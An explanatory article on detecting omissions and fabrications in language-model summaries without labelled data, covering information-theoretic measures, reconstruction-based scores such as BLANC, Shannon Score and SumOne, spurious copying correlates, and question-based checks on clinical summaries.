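# Detecting Information Loss in Language Model Summaries Without Labelled Data

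## What it means for a summary to lose information

A summary loses information when it leaves out content from the longer text it replaces. Large language models now do much of this summarising. They condense patient records, meeting transcripts and search results, and AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) condense their own working histories so that they can continue. The person or model using the summary often never goes back to the original. Detecting the loss "without labels" means detecting it when nobody has marked what the summary of that particular text left out or should have kept.

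The *source* is the full original input, whether one document or an agent's whole history. A *summary* is a shorter text that stands in for the source. A *compressed representation* is anything shorter, either text or numbers, that a model uses in place of the source.

### How a model holds a text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words mostly take one token each, while words in other languages take more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". To write, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. Training on this one task over trillions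 of tokens gives a model a large stock of facts and patterns, called its *prior knowledge*, which shapes the probabilities it assigns even before it sees any particular source.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers to make a prediction. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer updates this vector using attention, which brings in material from earlier positions, and a small network that works on that position alone. The vector at one position and one layer is called an *activation*, or hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vector after the last layer as the input to a final readout, which turns it into one score per vocabulary token and then into probabilities.

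A shortened source can take three forms. The most familiar is a written summary, which anyone can read and compare with the original. The second is *memory tokens*, a few learned vectors that go into a model's input in place of a long text and that no person can read directly. *Data Distribution Matters* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "soft" compression, as opposed to "hard" compression, which keeps selected words or writes a summary. The third is the model's own hidden state, because a vector computed late in a text may have to represent much of what came before, even when nobody has asked for a summary. Mamba models, for example, carry along a state that stays the same size however long the text is, instead of looking back at every earlier token.

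### Omission and fabrication

A summary can go wrong through *omission*, when content of the source is missing from the compressed representation, or *fabrication*, when a summary or reconstruction contains content that the source does not support. If a council approves a budget on condition of an audit, minutes that leave out the audit contain an omission, and minutes that give the wrong budget amount contain a fabrication.

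Fabrications are easier to check than omissions because a checker can take a fabricated sentence from the summary and look for support in the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no output to inspect. A *faithful* summary states only what the source supports, so it may still omit a great deal, and even an empty summary counts as faithful.

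Language models have shown the same imbalance when they do the checking. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and asked for the missing items. An ordinary file-comparison program would solve this easily. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that penalises both missed items and false reports. When the researchers inserted foreign lines at the same rate instead, the three models they retested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores on the deletion task by 35.7% on average, which fits the researchers' explanation that attention works by matching against tokens that are present, and a gap contains none. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are dated, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not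 Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance a year later in models that check clinical notes against transcripts.

Every summary omits something, but only some omissions matter to the reader. The next prescriber can do without a hospital patient's breakfast order, but needs to know about a penicillin allergy. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of a good summary on this difference. In its example, an adviser briefs a politician, and the briefing succeeds if the politician makes the same decisions from it as from the full documents. However, the summariser seldom knows which decisions the reader will face. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) considers a single known question and tests whether the compressed text still contains the evidence for its answer. Passing this test does not show that the text has kept the evidence needed for other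 questions.

### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory measures content by how far it reduces uncertainty. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss yields 1 bit and an event with a 90% chance yields only 0.15. *Entropy* is the average surprisal, that is, the uncertainty about X before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*Mutual information* is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a source T and its summary S,

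I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

where H(T | S) is the uncertainty about the source that remains once the summary is in hand. *Cross-entropy* is the average surprisal for a predictor that uses probabilities q while the outcomes really follow p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Cross-entropy never falls below the entropy, and it equals the entropy only when q matches p. Nobody knows the true probabilities of patient records or meetings, so in practice we estimate cross-entropy, using a language model's next-token probabilities as q. The sum of −log₂ q over the tokens of a real text is the number of bits needed to encode that text under the model. A high number of bits can therefore mean that the summary dropped a lot, or only that the model predicts badly.

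Now suppose a second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the source from the summary. Its output R is a *reconstruction*, and the *data-processing inequality* limits what it can achieve:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Processing a summary cannot restore information that the summary dropped. This limit applies only if the summary is the reconstructor's sole access to the source. A model that can reopen the source, or that memorised it in training, may be able to recover the missing information that way. Without such access, a reconstructor can still guess from prior knowledge, and good guesses are hard to tell from recovered content.

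A reconstruction can be highly accurate even when the summary has lost information. Suppose a source holds four independent yes/no facts. Three are equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so they carry 1 bit each. The fourth is "yes" in 90% of sources, so it carries 0.47 bits, for a total of 3.47. A summary reports the first three facts and drops the fourth. The reconstructor copies the three and always fills in "yes" for the other. On average, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9) / 4 = 97.5% of facts right. But its last answer never varies, so it has no mutual information with the truth, and all 0.47 bits are lost. The reconstruction is wrong for every source where the fourth answer is "no". If the fact is "has no drug allergies", the errors affect the patients who have allergies, for whom the fact matters most. Experiments with memory tokens have found reconstructors replacing source facts with prior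 knowledge in this way.

Cross-entropy is somewhat more informative than accuracy here. A reconstructor that gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average cross-entropy of 0.47 bits on the dropped fact, exactly the amount of information lost. One that gives "yes" 99% averages 0.68 bits, although both would write the same answer and have the same 97.5% accuracy. Log-probability scores therefore penalise overconfidence that accuracy does not detect. They are still averages, however, and half a bit is easy to miss among the thousands of bits in a long document.

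### Absent, or present and unusable

Shannon's information measures do not account for the effort needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computing power could break the code, but are almost useless to a reader without that power. They therefore define *usable information* relative to a set of permitted predictors, as the drop in the best cross-entropy those predictors can reach once they see the data. Decryption raises usable information from about zero to a great deal. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing can make existing information easier to use without creating any. A later step may therefore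 recover content that a compressed representation holds in an awkward form, but not content it lacks.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, often failed to use information present in its activations. The prompts assigned a value to a key, added hundreds of tokens of filler with a competing assignment, and then asked for the original key's value. On trials where the model answered wrongly, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct value from the model's final-layer activation. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe succeeded 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Because the probe's output is computed from the activation, the data-processing inequality implies that the activation must have contained information about the correct value. At a distance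 of 1,024 tokens, restating the assignment close to the question raised the model's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The main tests used artificial tasks and models of two to three billion parameters, and the researchers do not claim that the same explanation covers every failure on long documents.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found a contrasting case in Mamba. They gave the model a person's name, followed by a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model needed to keep only one number, so the limited size of its state should not have mattered. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Adding one marker word before the right entry more than doubled an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. In a version with professions instead of numbers, probes of the model's state after the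 entry recovered the target less well without the marker, so the researchers concluded that the model was failing to store the information rather than to read it out.

Although a successful probe proves that information is present, a failed probe is only weak evidence that it is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it. Yarden and colleagues also intervened on the values that control how strongly each token writes to the state. They copied these values from the marked run into the unmarked run for the ten digits of the number, and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. This showed that the number had never been properly written to the state in the unmarked run. In standard transformers, information may more often be present but unusable, since a mathematical proof holds that their hidden states almost always identify the input. The distinction matters for repairs because a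 better reader or a reminder can recover unusable content, but recovering absent content requires returning to the source.

### What "without labels" covers

A label here is a person's annotation of what a summary lost or should have kept. Methods that don't use labels differ in how much they rely on human judgement in other ways.

The strictest methods are *training-free*: they run an existing model and read off a number. Karkehabadi and colleagues pick a fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well", and change it to "two thirds". They then compute the probability a model gives to the same fixed summary under each version of the source. If the summary reports the fact, the edit should make the summary less probable. If the summary omits the fact, the edit should matter little. In symbols the signal is

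Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where X is the source, X′ the edited source, and ℓ the average log-probability per token of the summary S. A small Δ suggests an omission. The method needs no labelled summaries, though somebody must still choose which fact to test.

*Self-supervised* training uses the text itself as the correct answer. Lv and colleagues train an encoder to compress a passage into memory tokens from which a fixed decoder can reconstruct it. The training objective rewards a high probability for the original words. Any text can be used, so training data is nearly unlimited. However, the objective does not account for importance, so it penalizes a wrong dose no more than an equally surprising wrong adjective.

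Other methods use a *judge model*, a second model that reads the source and summary and reports problems. The summaries being checked need no labels, but developers have already trained the judge on human examples and preferences, and the detector misses whatever the judge misses, which may include omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) describes a "reference-free" detector for clinical summaries that comes even closer to using labels. It needs no reference summary for the one being tested, but it learned what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. Those summaries effectively serve as labels, so the method is a borderline case.

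### Testing a signal

All these methods produce a *proxy*, a measurable signal used in place of a direct check of what was lost. To test whether a proxy tracks the loss, researchers need cases where they already know which information is missing, so a detector that runs without labels can still depend on them for validation. Karkehabadi and colleagues used a rule to delete one fact from each of 80 summaries and kept the complete versions for comparison. Lei and Liu used question-answering datasets in which annotators had marked the supporting sentences.

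The usual measure of a detector's performance is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Karkehabadi and colleagues reached 0.764 to 0.825 across four models using up to three replacement facts per summary, compared with 0.640 for the best text-only method they tried.

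AUROC measures how well a detector ranks flawed summaries above sound ones, but it doesn't determine the score at which to flag a summary. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.83 might catch 70% of summaries with serious omissions while flagging 20% of the sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 summaries had serious omissions, staff would get 35 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

A *paired comparison* is a less demanding test. It measures how often the detector scores a text with information loss as worse than the same text without it. Chance is again 50%. The design removes differences between sources, and it can also rule out trivial explanations. Lei and Liu delete a supporting sentence and, separately, an equally long sentence from the same paragraph that does not support the answer, so a signal that only detects missing text gets no advantage. But paired scores can overstate how well a detector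 works. On the model Falcon-7B, the COVERAGE-TRACE signal ordered 72 of the 80 pairs correctly, or 90%, while its AUROC on the same summaries was 0.825. In ordinary use there is only one summary and no undamaged version to compare it with, which is why Fox and colleagues treat paired scores as an upper limit.

A method can also score well on either measure for the wrong reason. When Karkehabadi and colleagues swapped in edits meant for other facts, AUROC on Falcon-7B fell from 0.779 (with a single replacement) to 0.533, so the signal did depend on the chosen fact. They then reworded the fact without changing its meaning and subtracted the model's response to the new wording. AUROC dropped to 0.610, which means that much of the apparent sensitivity to a missing fact was sensitivity to its phrasing.

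## Scoring a written summary by how well it helps a model recover the source

A good summary makes its source easier to guess. Someone who knows that a council approved its budget on condition of an audit can fill gaps in the minutes better than someone who knows nothing about the meeting. Researchers can test a summary without labels by hiding part of the source, asking a model to predict the hidden part with and without the summary, and measuring how much the summary improves the prediction.

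*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021) traces the idea to a 1998 experiment by Hovy and Lin. Three people each guessed a document letter by letter. One could look at the document, one could look only at a summary, and one had no help. The better the summary, the fewer guesses its reader should need. Hovy and Lin found differences of about an order of magnitude between the three people. Guessing without help sometimes took more than three hours, which made the method too slow for routine use, but a language model can do the guessing in seconds.

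### Filling in hidden words

Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, used BERT, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words. Their BLANC score takes the source one sentence at a time and hides every sixth word, skipping words of fewer than four characters. It repeats this from six starting positions so that every longer word gets a turn. BERT fills the blanks twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops of the same length, so that the length of the input cannot affect the comparison. The score is the gain in accuracy:

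BLANC = A(summary) − A(filler) = (gained − lost) / total

Here "gained" is the number of hidden words that BERT gets right only with the summary, and "lost" is the number it gets right only with the full stops. If a source has 1,000 hidden words and the summary gains 60 and loses 20, BLANC is 0.04. Typical scores run from 0 to 0.3.

The researchers compared BLANC scores with annotators' ratings of overall quality. The correlation was 0.22 across 855 summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and 0.34 on the 300 summaries that people had written. A much simpler method, which compares word frequencies in the source and summary, did slightly better on both sets (0.28 and 0.37). BLANC did better on summaries under 5% of the source's length, where its correlation was 0.18 and the word-frequency method's was not statistically significant.

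### Counting the bits a summary saves

BLANC marks each guess as right or wrong. Egan and colleagues used probabilities instead, so that a summary gets credit for making the right word more likely even if it is still not the model's first choice. Let L(T) be the total surprisal of the source T under a language model, and L(T | S) the total when the summary S comes first in the model's input. They define two scores:

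Information Difference = L(T) − L(T | S)

Shannon Score = [L(T) − L(T | S)] / [L(T) − L(T | T)]

The second score divides how much the summary helps the model by how much the source itself would help. A model given the source corresponds to the player in the 1998 game who could see the document.

In their example, a news story about a whale's record migration has a surprisal of 580 under GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An accurate one-sentence summary lowers this to 482, and the story itself lowers it to 52. The accurate summary therefore has an Information Difference of 98 and a Shannon Score of 98/528, or 0.19. The researchers also used the story's vocabulary to write a nonsense sentence, in which a humpback tells "CNN mammals" that Baja used to be a website. This sentence lowers the surprisal to 540, giving an Information Difference of 40. Although entirely false, it scores about two fifths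 as high as the accurate summary because it contains words that appear in the source.

GPT-2's context window was limited to 1,024 tokens, so the researchers scored each source sentence separately with the summary in front of it. Scores from larger versions of GPT-2 did not match human experts' judgments more closely. The larger versions predicted the source better both with and without the summary, and the difference between the two hardly changed.

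### Scoring a summariser instead of a summary

If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the average Information Difference over many sources would equal the mutual information between sources and summaries. In COSMIC, Darrin and colleagues estimate this mutual information directly. They convert every source and summary into an embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning. They then fit a mixture of four bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculate the mutual information from the fitted densities.

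They also prove why this should matter to a reader whose task is unknown. Suppose the task is to sort texts into categories, and the reader makes the best possible guess from the summary. The error rate P then satisfies

P ≤ 1 − κ · exp(I(T; S))

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the summaries. A second inequality gives a minimum error rate, which cannot rise as mutual information rises. The researchers acknowledge that both bounds may be loose, so they ran four classifiers on sources and summaries and checked how often the labels agreed. COSMIC's correlations with this agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.63 and BLANC's from 0.59 to 0.66, so the stronger theory brought no visible gain on these tasks.

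COSMIC needs a whole collection of sources and summaries, so it can rate a summariser but cannot flag one bad summary. Mutual information also does not measure whether a summary is true. A summariser that always wrote "approved" for "rejected" and "rejected" for "approved" would lose no information in Shannon's sense, since anyone who knew the rule could undo the swap. Darrin and colleagues warn that a summary could also score highly because of patterns that no human reader would notice or understand.

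Researchers have tested all these scores on SummEval, a collection of summaries that 17 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts rated the summaries on four qualities, including "consistency", which means how well the summary's facts agree with the source, and "relevance", which means how well it selects the source's important content. The last two rows are simple statistics for comparison.

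| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| COSMIC | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

COSMIC's row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Darrin and colleagues calculated their score on summaries without ratings and the other rows use the rated ones. All the figures are Kendall correlations between the score's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking. A value of 0.66 means that the two rankings put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order. Each system's position is based on an average over 100 articles, which smooths out errors on individual summaries, so these figures are weak evidence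 of whether a low score on one summary means that it lost information. BLANC's correlation of 0.22, given above, is for individual summaries and is a better guide to that.

Egan and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring omission. They compared the Shannon Score with human judgements of coverage, meaning how much of a reference summary's content another summary contains, in two older news collections. The score's correlation with coverage was 0.29 on the 2001 collection, which was not statistically significant, and 0.57 on the 2002 collection. Simple word overlap with the reference summary reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.91, but it had an unfair advantage because the human judges had used the same reference.

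### Training a summariser on reconstruction

By late 2026 the idea had become a way to train summarisers as well as score them. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to shorten the working histories of AI agents. In this process, called *compaction*, the agent discards its older steps and continues from a summary of them plus its most recent steps.

Training begins with an old stretch of history from a web-search or programming agent. The summariser, a two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, writes a summary of it. The training program cuts the same history into blocks of about 512 tokens, at natural breaks where possible, and hides a random half of them. The reconstructor, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, then tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the visible blocks, the recent steps and the summary. The reconstructor is frozen (it does not learn during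 training), so only the summariser can improve the result.

A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compares each reconstructed block with the original. Precision, p, is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports, and recall, r, is the share of the original that the reconstruction recovers. If a block holds ten facts and the reconstructor writes eight statements, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. The reward for a summary is

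R = average of (r + p) over the hidden blocks − λ · (summary length / maximum length)

with λ set to 0.1. For each history, the summariser writes eight candidate summaries, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO makes it more likely to write like those that scored above the group's average. After 600 rounds of this, the researchers discard the reconstructor and judge and keep only the summariser.

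The theoretical argument uses the conditional form of mutual information. Let M be the hidden blocks, V the visible ones and C the rest of the agent's context. The information that the summary adds about the hidden blocks is

I(S; M | V, C) = H(M | V, C) − H(M | S, V, C)

The first term is the uncertainty about the hidden blocks before anyone reads the summary, so the summary cannot change it. A summary that lowers the second term must add information. SumOne uses the judge's marks as a proxy for the second term and does not calculate either term. The proxy works only to the extent that the reconstructor can use the summary's contents and the judge can recognise a correct reconstruction.

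Unlike BLANC, the reward does not include a baseline run without the summary. This does little harm in training, where the eight candidates describe the same history and are compared only with each other. It would matter if someone used the score to check a single summary, because a history full of routine program output is easy to reconstruct from almost any summary, or even from none.

### What the training achieved

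Zhang and colleagues tested SumOne on three benchmarks. In DeepSearchQA, a web-search agent answers research questions and is scored with F1. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming agent tries to fix real software faults, and its score is the share it resolves. LongMemEval-S tests memory more directly, with questions about long previous conversations. In the table below, "self-summary" means that the agent summarised its own history. "Quality reward" means that the researchers trained the same small model on a judge's direct opinion of each summary instead of on reconstruction.

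| Method | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Self-summary | 0.44 | 0.56 | not reported |
| Small model, no training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Small model, quality reward | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

On the two agent benchmarks, SumOne scored within 0.04 of using the full history, at roughly a quarter of the cost. The comparison with the quality reward is the most useful because both versions had the same starting model, training data and length penalty. The version trained with the reconstruction reward scored higher on all three benchmarks, which is good evidence that this reward captures something about lost information that a judge's overall impression does not.

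SumOne did much worse on LongMemEval-S, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.77 for the full history, so a large share of the answers was lost with the discarded text. One likely reason for the contrast is that a search agent can look up a fact again and a programming agent can reopen a file, but a remark dropped from an old conversation can't be recovered. The training histories also came only from search and programming, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

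Even SumOne's small gain over the untrained model, from 0.43 to 0.47, is hard to interpret because its summaries were nearly twice as long, at 11% of the original length against 6%. On questions that combine several conversations, the untrained model did better, at 0.51 against 0.41. A fair comparison would hold length constant, as some later experiments with reader models do.

Task scores also depend on both how much information a summary keeps and how easy that information is to use. When the researchers tried SumOne with other agents, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.46 on DeepSearchQA with SumOne's summaries and 0.38 with the full history. Since summarising cannot add information about the history, it must have made the existing information easier to use. An agent can therefore do well with a summary that has lost a good deal of information. Agents can also fail after compaction in ways that average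 benchmark scores do not reveal.

### How little one fact weighs

Reconstruction scores add up small contributions from the whole source, so a single fact has little effect. In SumOne, a history of 32,000 tokens makes about 64 blocks, of which 32 are hidden. Suppose each block holds ten facts, and the summary leaves out one fact that the reconstructor then misses. Recall on that block falls by 0.1, and the average over the 32 hidden blocks falls by about 0.003, on a scale that runs up to 2. If stating the fact takes a sentence that is 3% of the maximum length, the added length penalty cancels the gain. Training would therefore not favour including the sentence, whether the fact is a file's timestamp or a user's instruction never to delete the database.

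Repetition makes the problem worse, because people tend to repeat what matters. If an instruction appears in two blocks, the program hides both only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the reconstructor can copy the instruction from a visible block, and the summary gets no credit for including it. Egan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let GPT-2 read the preceding sentences of the source. The extra context lowered the surprisal more without the summary than with it, so the summary made less difference. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found a related effect. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text on average, falls when the text repeats itself, even if the repetition is a mistake.

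BLANC never hides words of fewer than four characters, so it does not test whether a model can recover "no", "not" or "50". A summary that drops the "not" from "do not resuscitate" can lose points only if the change makes a longer word harder to guess.

Short fabrications are just as easy to miss. SumOne's precision measures false statements in the reconstruction, not in the summary, so a fabricated sentence lowers precision only if the reconstructor repeats it in a hidden block. If the block's other ten statements are correct, its precision then falls from 1 to 10/11, and the average again changes by about 0.003.

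I have found no experiment that plants one plausible false sentence in a summary and measures how these scores respond.

The closest evidence comes from *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers added up to five sentences from unrelated documents to summaries of scientific papers. A sound score should fall with each addition, but BLANC's did not fall at any step. The researchers could not calculate a rank correlation for BLANC, which normally happens when a score does not change at all, so a fault in the test setup may partly explain the result. The added sentences were also off-topic, whereas a dangerous fabrication usually fits its surroundings.

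The same study asked 20 people, including researchers and nurses, to choose between summaries written in answer to their own questions. BLANC's agreement with their choices was 0.018, where 0 is chance. None of the other scores did well either. The best reached 0.173, and those from two language-model judges ranged from −0.179 to 0.158. These readers wanted particular information, and a score that weighs all content alike doesn't account for which information a reader wants.

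### Length and copying

The easiest way to make a source more predictable is to write a longer summary. In Vasilyev and colleagues' data, BLANC had a correlation of 0.75 with the summary's length as a share of the source, compared with 0.31 for human ratings. Information Difference had a correlation of 0.54 with summary length, compared with 0.21 for the experts' relevance ratings. Some of this is legitimate, since a longer summary can hold more information. But when a user compares a long summary with a short one, the difference in score may mostly reflect the difference in length.

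A penalty for length helps only if it applies at the lengths that people actually use. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) gives the formula

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + exp(20 · summary length / source length − 10))

The factor is 0.5 for a summary half as long as its source and close to zero for a near-complete copy. But it is above 0.997 for summaries at both 5% and 20% of the source's length, so it barely distinguishes them. SumOne's penalty applies at every length, but its strength, λ, has to be set by trial and error. Doubling λ to 0.2 reduced the LongMemEval-S score from 0.47 to 0.38.

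A summary can also raise its score by copying sentences from the source word for word. A copied sentence becomes very easy for the model to predict, while a good paraphrase helps less. Vasilyev and colleagues describe a safeguard that skips copied sentences, but they left it off for most of their results.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, showed that copying can badly distort a score. They studied FactCC and DAE, two models trained to judge whether a summary is faithful. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings but 0.59 with the average length of copied passages. For DAE the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Copying is a *spurious correlate* of faithfulness. The two are correlated in ordinary data because copied text is usually faithful, but the amount of copying can't be used to tell a faithful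 paraphrase from an unfaithful one.

When the researchers ranked 16 summarisation systems, DAE put 80% of pairs in the same order as human judges, but ranking by copied length alone did so for 81%. Among systems that were both faithful and inclined to paraphrase, DAE's accuracy fell to 38%, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then trained a new detector with a second objective that penalised it for encoding how much a summary had copied. Its accuracy was 85% overall and 59% in the difficult group, so the reliance on copying was partly avoidable.

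FactCC and DAE do not use reconstruction, but the SummEval table above suggests that the same concern applies to scores that do. On consistency, the average length of copied passages scored 0.65, slightly above the 0.63 of both Shannon-game scores, so those scores may detect little about factual agreement beyond copying. On relevance, the Shannon-game scores reached 0.60 and 0.66, against 0.29 for the length of copied passages, so copying cannot explain all of their success.

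Manakul and Gales (2022), in *Podcast Summary Assessment*, later found the problem on much longer sources, podcast transcripts that averaged about 6,400 words. They tested scores that compare a summary with its source through questions or logical entailment, but they did not test BLANC. When the comparison included systems that copy sentences, most of these scores had a weak negative correlation with the human ranking, between −0.11 and −0.19. With those systems removed, the correlation for one question-based score rose from −0.11 to 0.52. Models trained on human ratings reached about 0.90, but a model that could read only 512 tokens did as well as one that could read 4,096. The researchers suspect that both had learned to judge the summary's style without using the transcript.

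Using language models as judges has not solved this problem. In Cachola and colleagues' tests, most of the judges' scores changed steadily when another model lengthened or shortened a summary without changing its content.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object more generally that a score of this kind uses one text-generating model to evaluate another, so it favours models similar to the evaluator and can give lower scores to better text, including text written by people. They add that a system can raise its score by optimising for it directly, and they recommend using such scores to diagnose a model's behaviour but not to measure progress. SumOne is trained by optimising such a score, and its summariser and reconstructor come from the same model family, so the summariser could in principle have learned a style that mainly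 suits Qwen models. The evidence is against this, since its summaries beat self-summaries with all four agents from other families on both agent benchmarks.

### The reliability of human faithfulness labels

All the correlations with human ratings assume that the ratings are right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou questioned this for faithfulness in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026). By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But most datasets have a single yes-or-no label per summary, and the researchers suspected that annotators choose "faithful" when most of the sentences are supported.

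The researchers had five language models judge every sentence in four datasets, then scored each summary by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence verdicts. The minimum follows the strict rule, so one bad sentence gives the summary a zero, while the mean gives partial credit. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm changes the minimum much more than the mean. The researchers therefore worked out how accurate the models had to be for the comparison to hold, and checked 492 sentences by hand to confirm that the models were accurate enough.

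In 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the dataset, all five models flagged at least one unsupported sentence. A manual review of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The review was small, but it shows that many of the disagreements were errors by the human labellers.

Such annotation errors favour scores that average or add up over the text. Suppose a summary has nine correct sentences and one false one, and the annotator calls it faithful. A detector that finds the false sentence is marked wrong, while an averaging score is marked right because the nine correct sentences keep it high. BLANC, the Shannon-game scores and SumOne's reward are all of this type, so their agreement with human faithfulness labels may come partly from missing the same isolated errors that annotators miss.

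The size of this effect on the SummEval figures is unknown, because those experts rated consistency on a scale and the study examined yes-or-no labels. A small gap between the mean and the minimum would not rule the effect out, since the gap in the researchers' simulation of one dataset was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule. The effect mainly casts doubt on the consistency column, where copying already did as well as the Shannon-game scores. The relevance ratings are closer to a test for omissions, but they depend on a different judgement, which the study did not examine.

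## Finding omissions in medical summaries

Omitting one fact barely changes a score that averages over the whole source, but in medicine it can injure a patient. Omissions are also common. Lin and Welch cite a review in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts and found 46 omissions and 5 fabrications. *dont ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) describes a study in which language models' responses to medical cases could have caused serious harm in 23% of cases, and omissions accounted for 76% of those.

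A useful detector for medical summaries has to identify which fact is missing. One approach is to generate questions and check whether the summary contains the answers. Another is to convert the source and summary into vectors and look for parts of the source whose vectors are far from any in the summary.

### Asking questions in both directions

Two question-based scores from 2020 start from the summary. In Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, the method hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, and a trained model turns the sentence into a question whose answer is the hidden phrase. A second model answers the question from the source. The score is the word overlap (F1) between the two answers. QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, works almost the same way, but its answering model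 reads both texts:

QAGS = average, over questions q from S, of similarity(answer to q in T, answer to q in S)

where T is the source and S the summary. In one of FEQA's examples, a news article gives 5 March 1898 as the birth date of the world's oldest person, and the summary gives it as the date of her death. A question about when she died exposes the fabrication, because the article gives a different answer or none.

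Neither score can find an omission, since a question written from the summary can only ask about something the summary mentions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, therefore added a second set of questions, written from the source:

Precision = average, over questions from S, of F1(answer in T, answer in S)

Recall = Σ W(q) · [1 − P(no answer | S, q)] / Σ W(q), over questions from T

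W(q) is the importance of question q, and P(no answer | S, q) is the probability the answering model assigns to summary S not answering q. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

An invented discharge note reads: "A 71-year-old man came in with pneumonia. He is allergic to penicillin, so he received doxycycline for seven days. His daughter visited on Wednesday. A chest X-ray is due in six weeks." Its summary reads: "71-year-old man treated for pneumonia with doxycycline for seven days. Chest X-ray due in six weeks."

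| Question | Written from | Answer in source | Answer in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What illness did he have? | both | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Which antibiotic did he receive? | both | doxycycline | doxycycline |
| How long was the treatment? | both | seven days | seven days |
| When is the X-ray due? | both | in six weeks | in six weeks |
| Which drug is he allergic to? | source only | penicillin | none |
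| Who visited him? | source only | his daughter | none |

All four questions from the summary get matching answers, so precision is 1 and both QAGS and FEQA would pass the summary. Only the questions from the source reveal the missing allergy. With equal weights, recall is 4/6, or 0.67. On a longer record, one lost fact would barely lower the score, so the list of unanswered questions is more useful to a clinician than the score.

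Recall checks only that the summary contains some answer to each question. If the summary had named the wrong drug allergy, recall would count the question as answered, and only precision could catch the error. Scialom and colleagues accepted this because comparing answers by word overlap gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, such as "acetaminophen" for "paracetamol". QuestEval also discards any question that its answering model gets wrong on the text the question came from. If the model misreads the allergy sentence, QuestEval discards the question and misses the omission.

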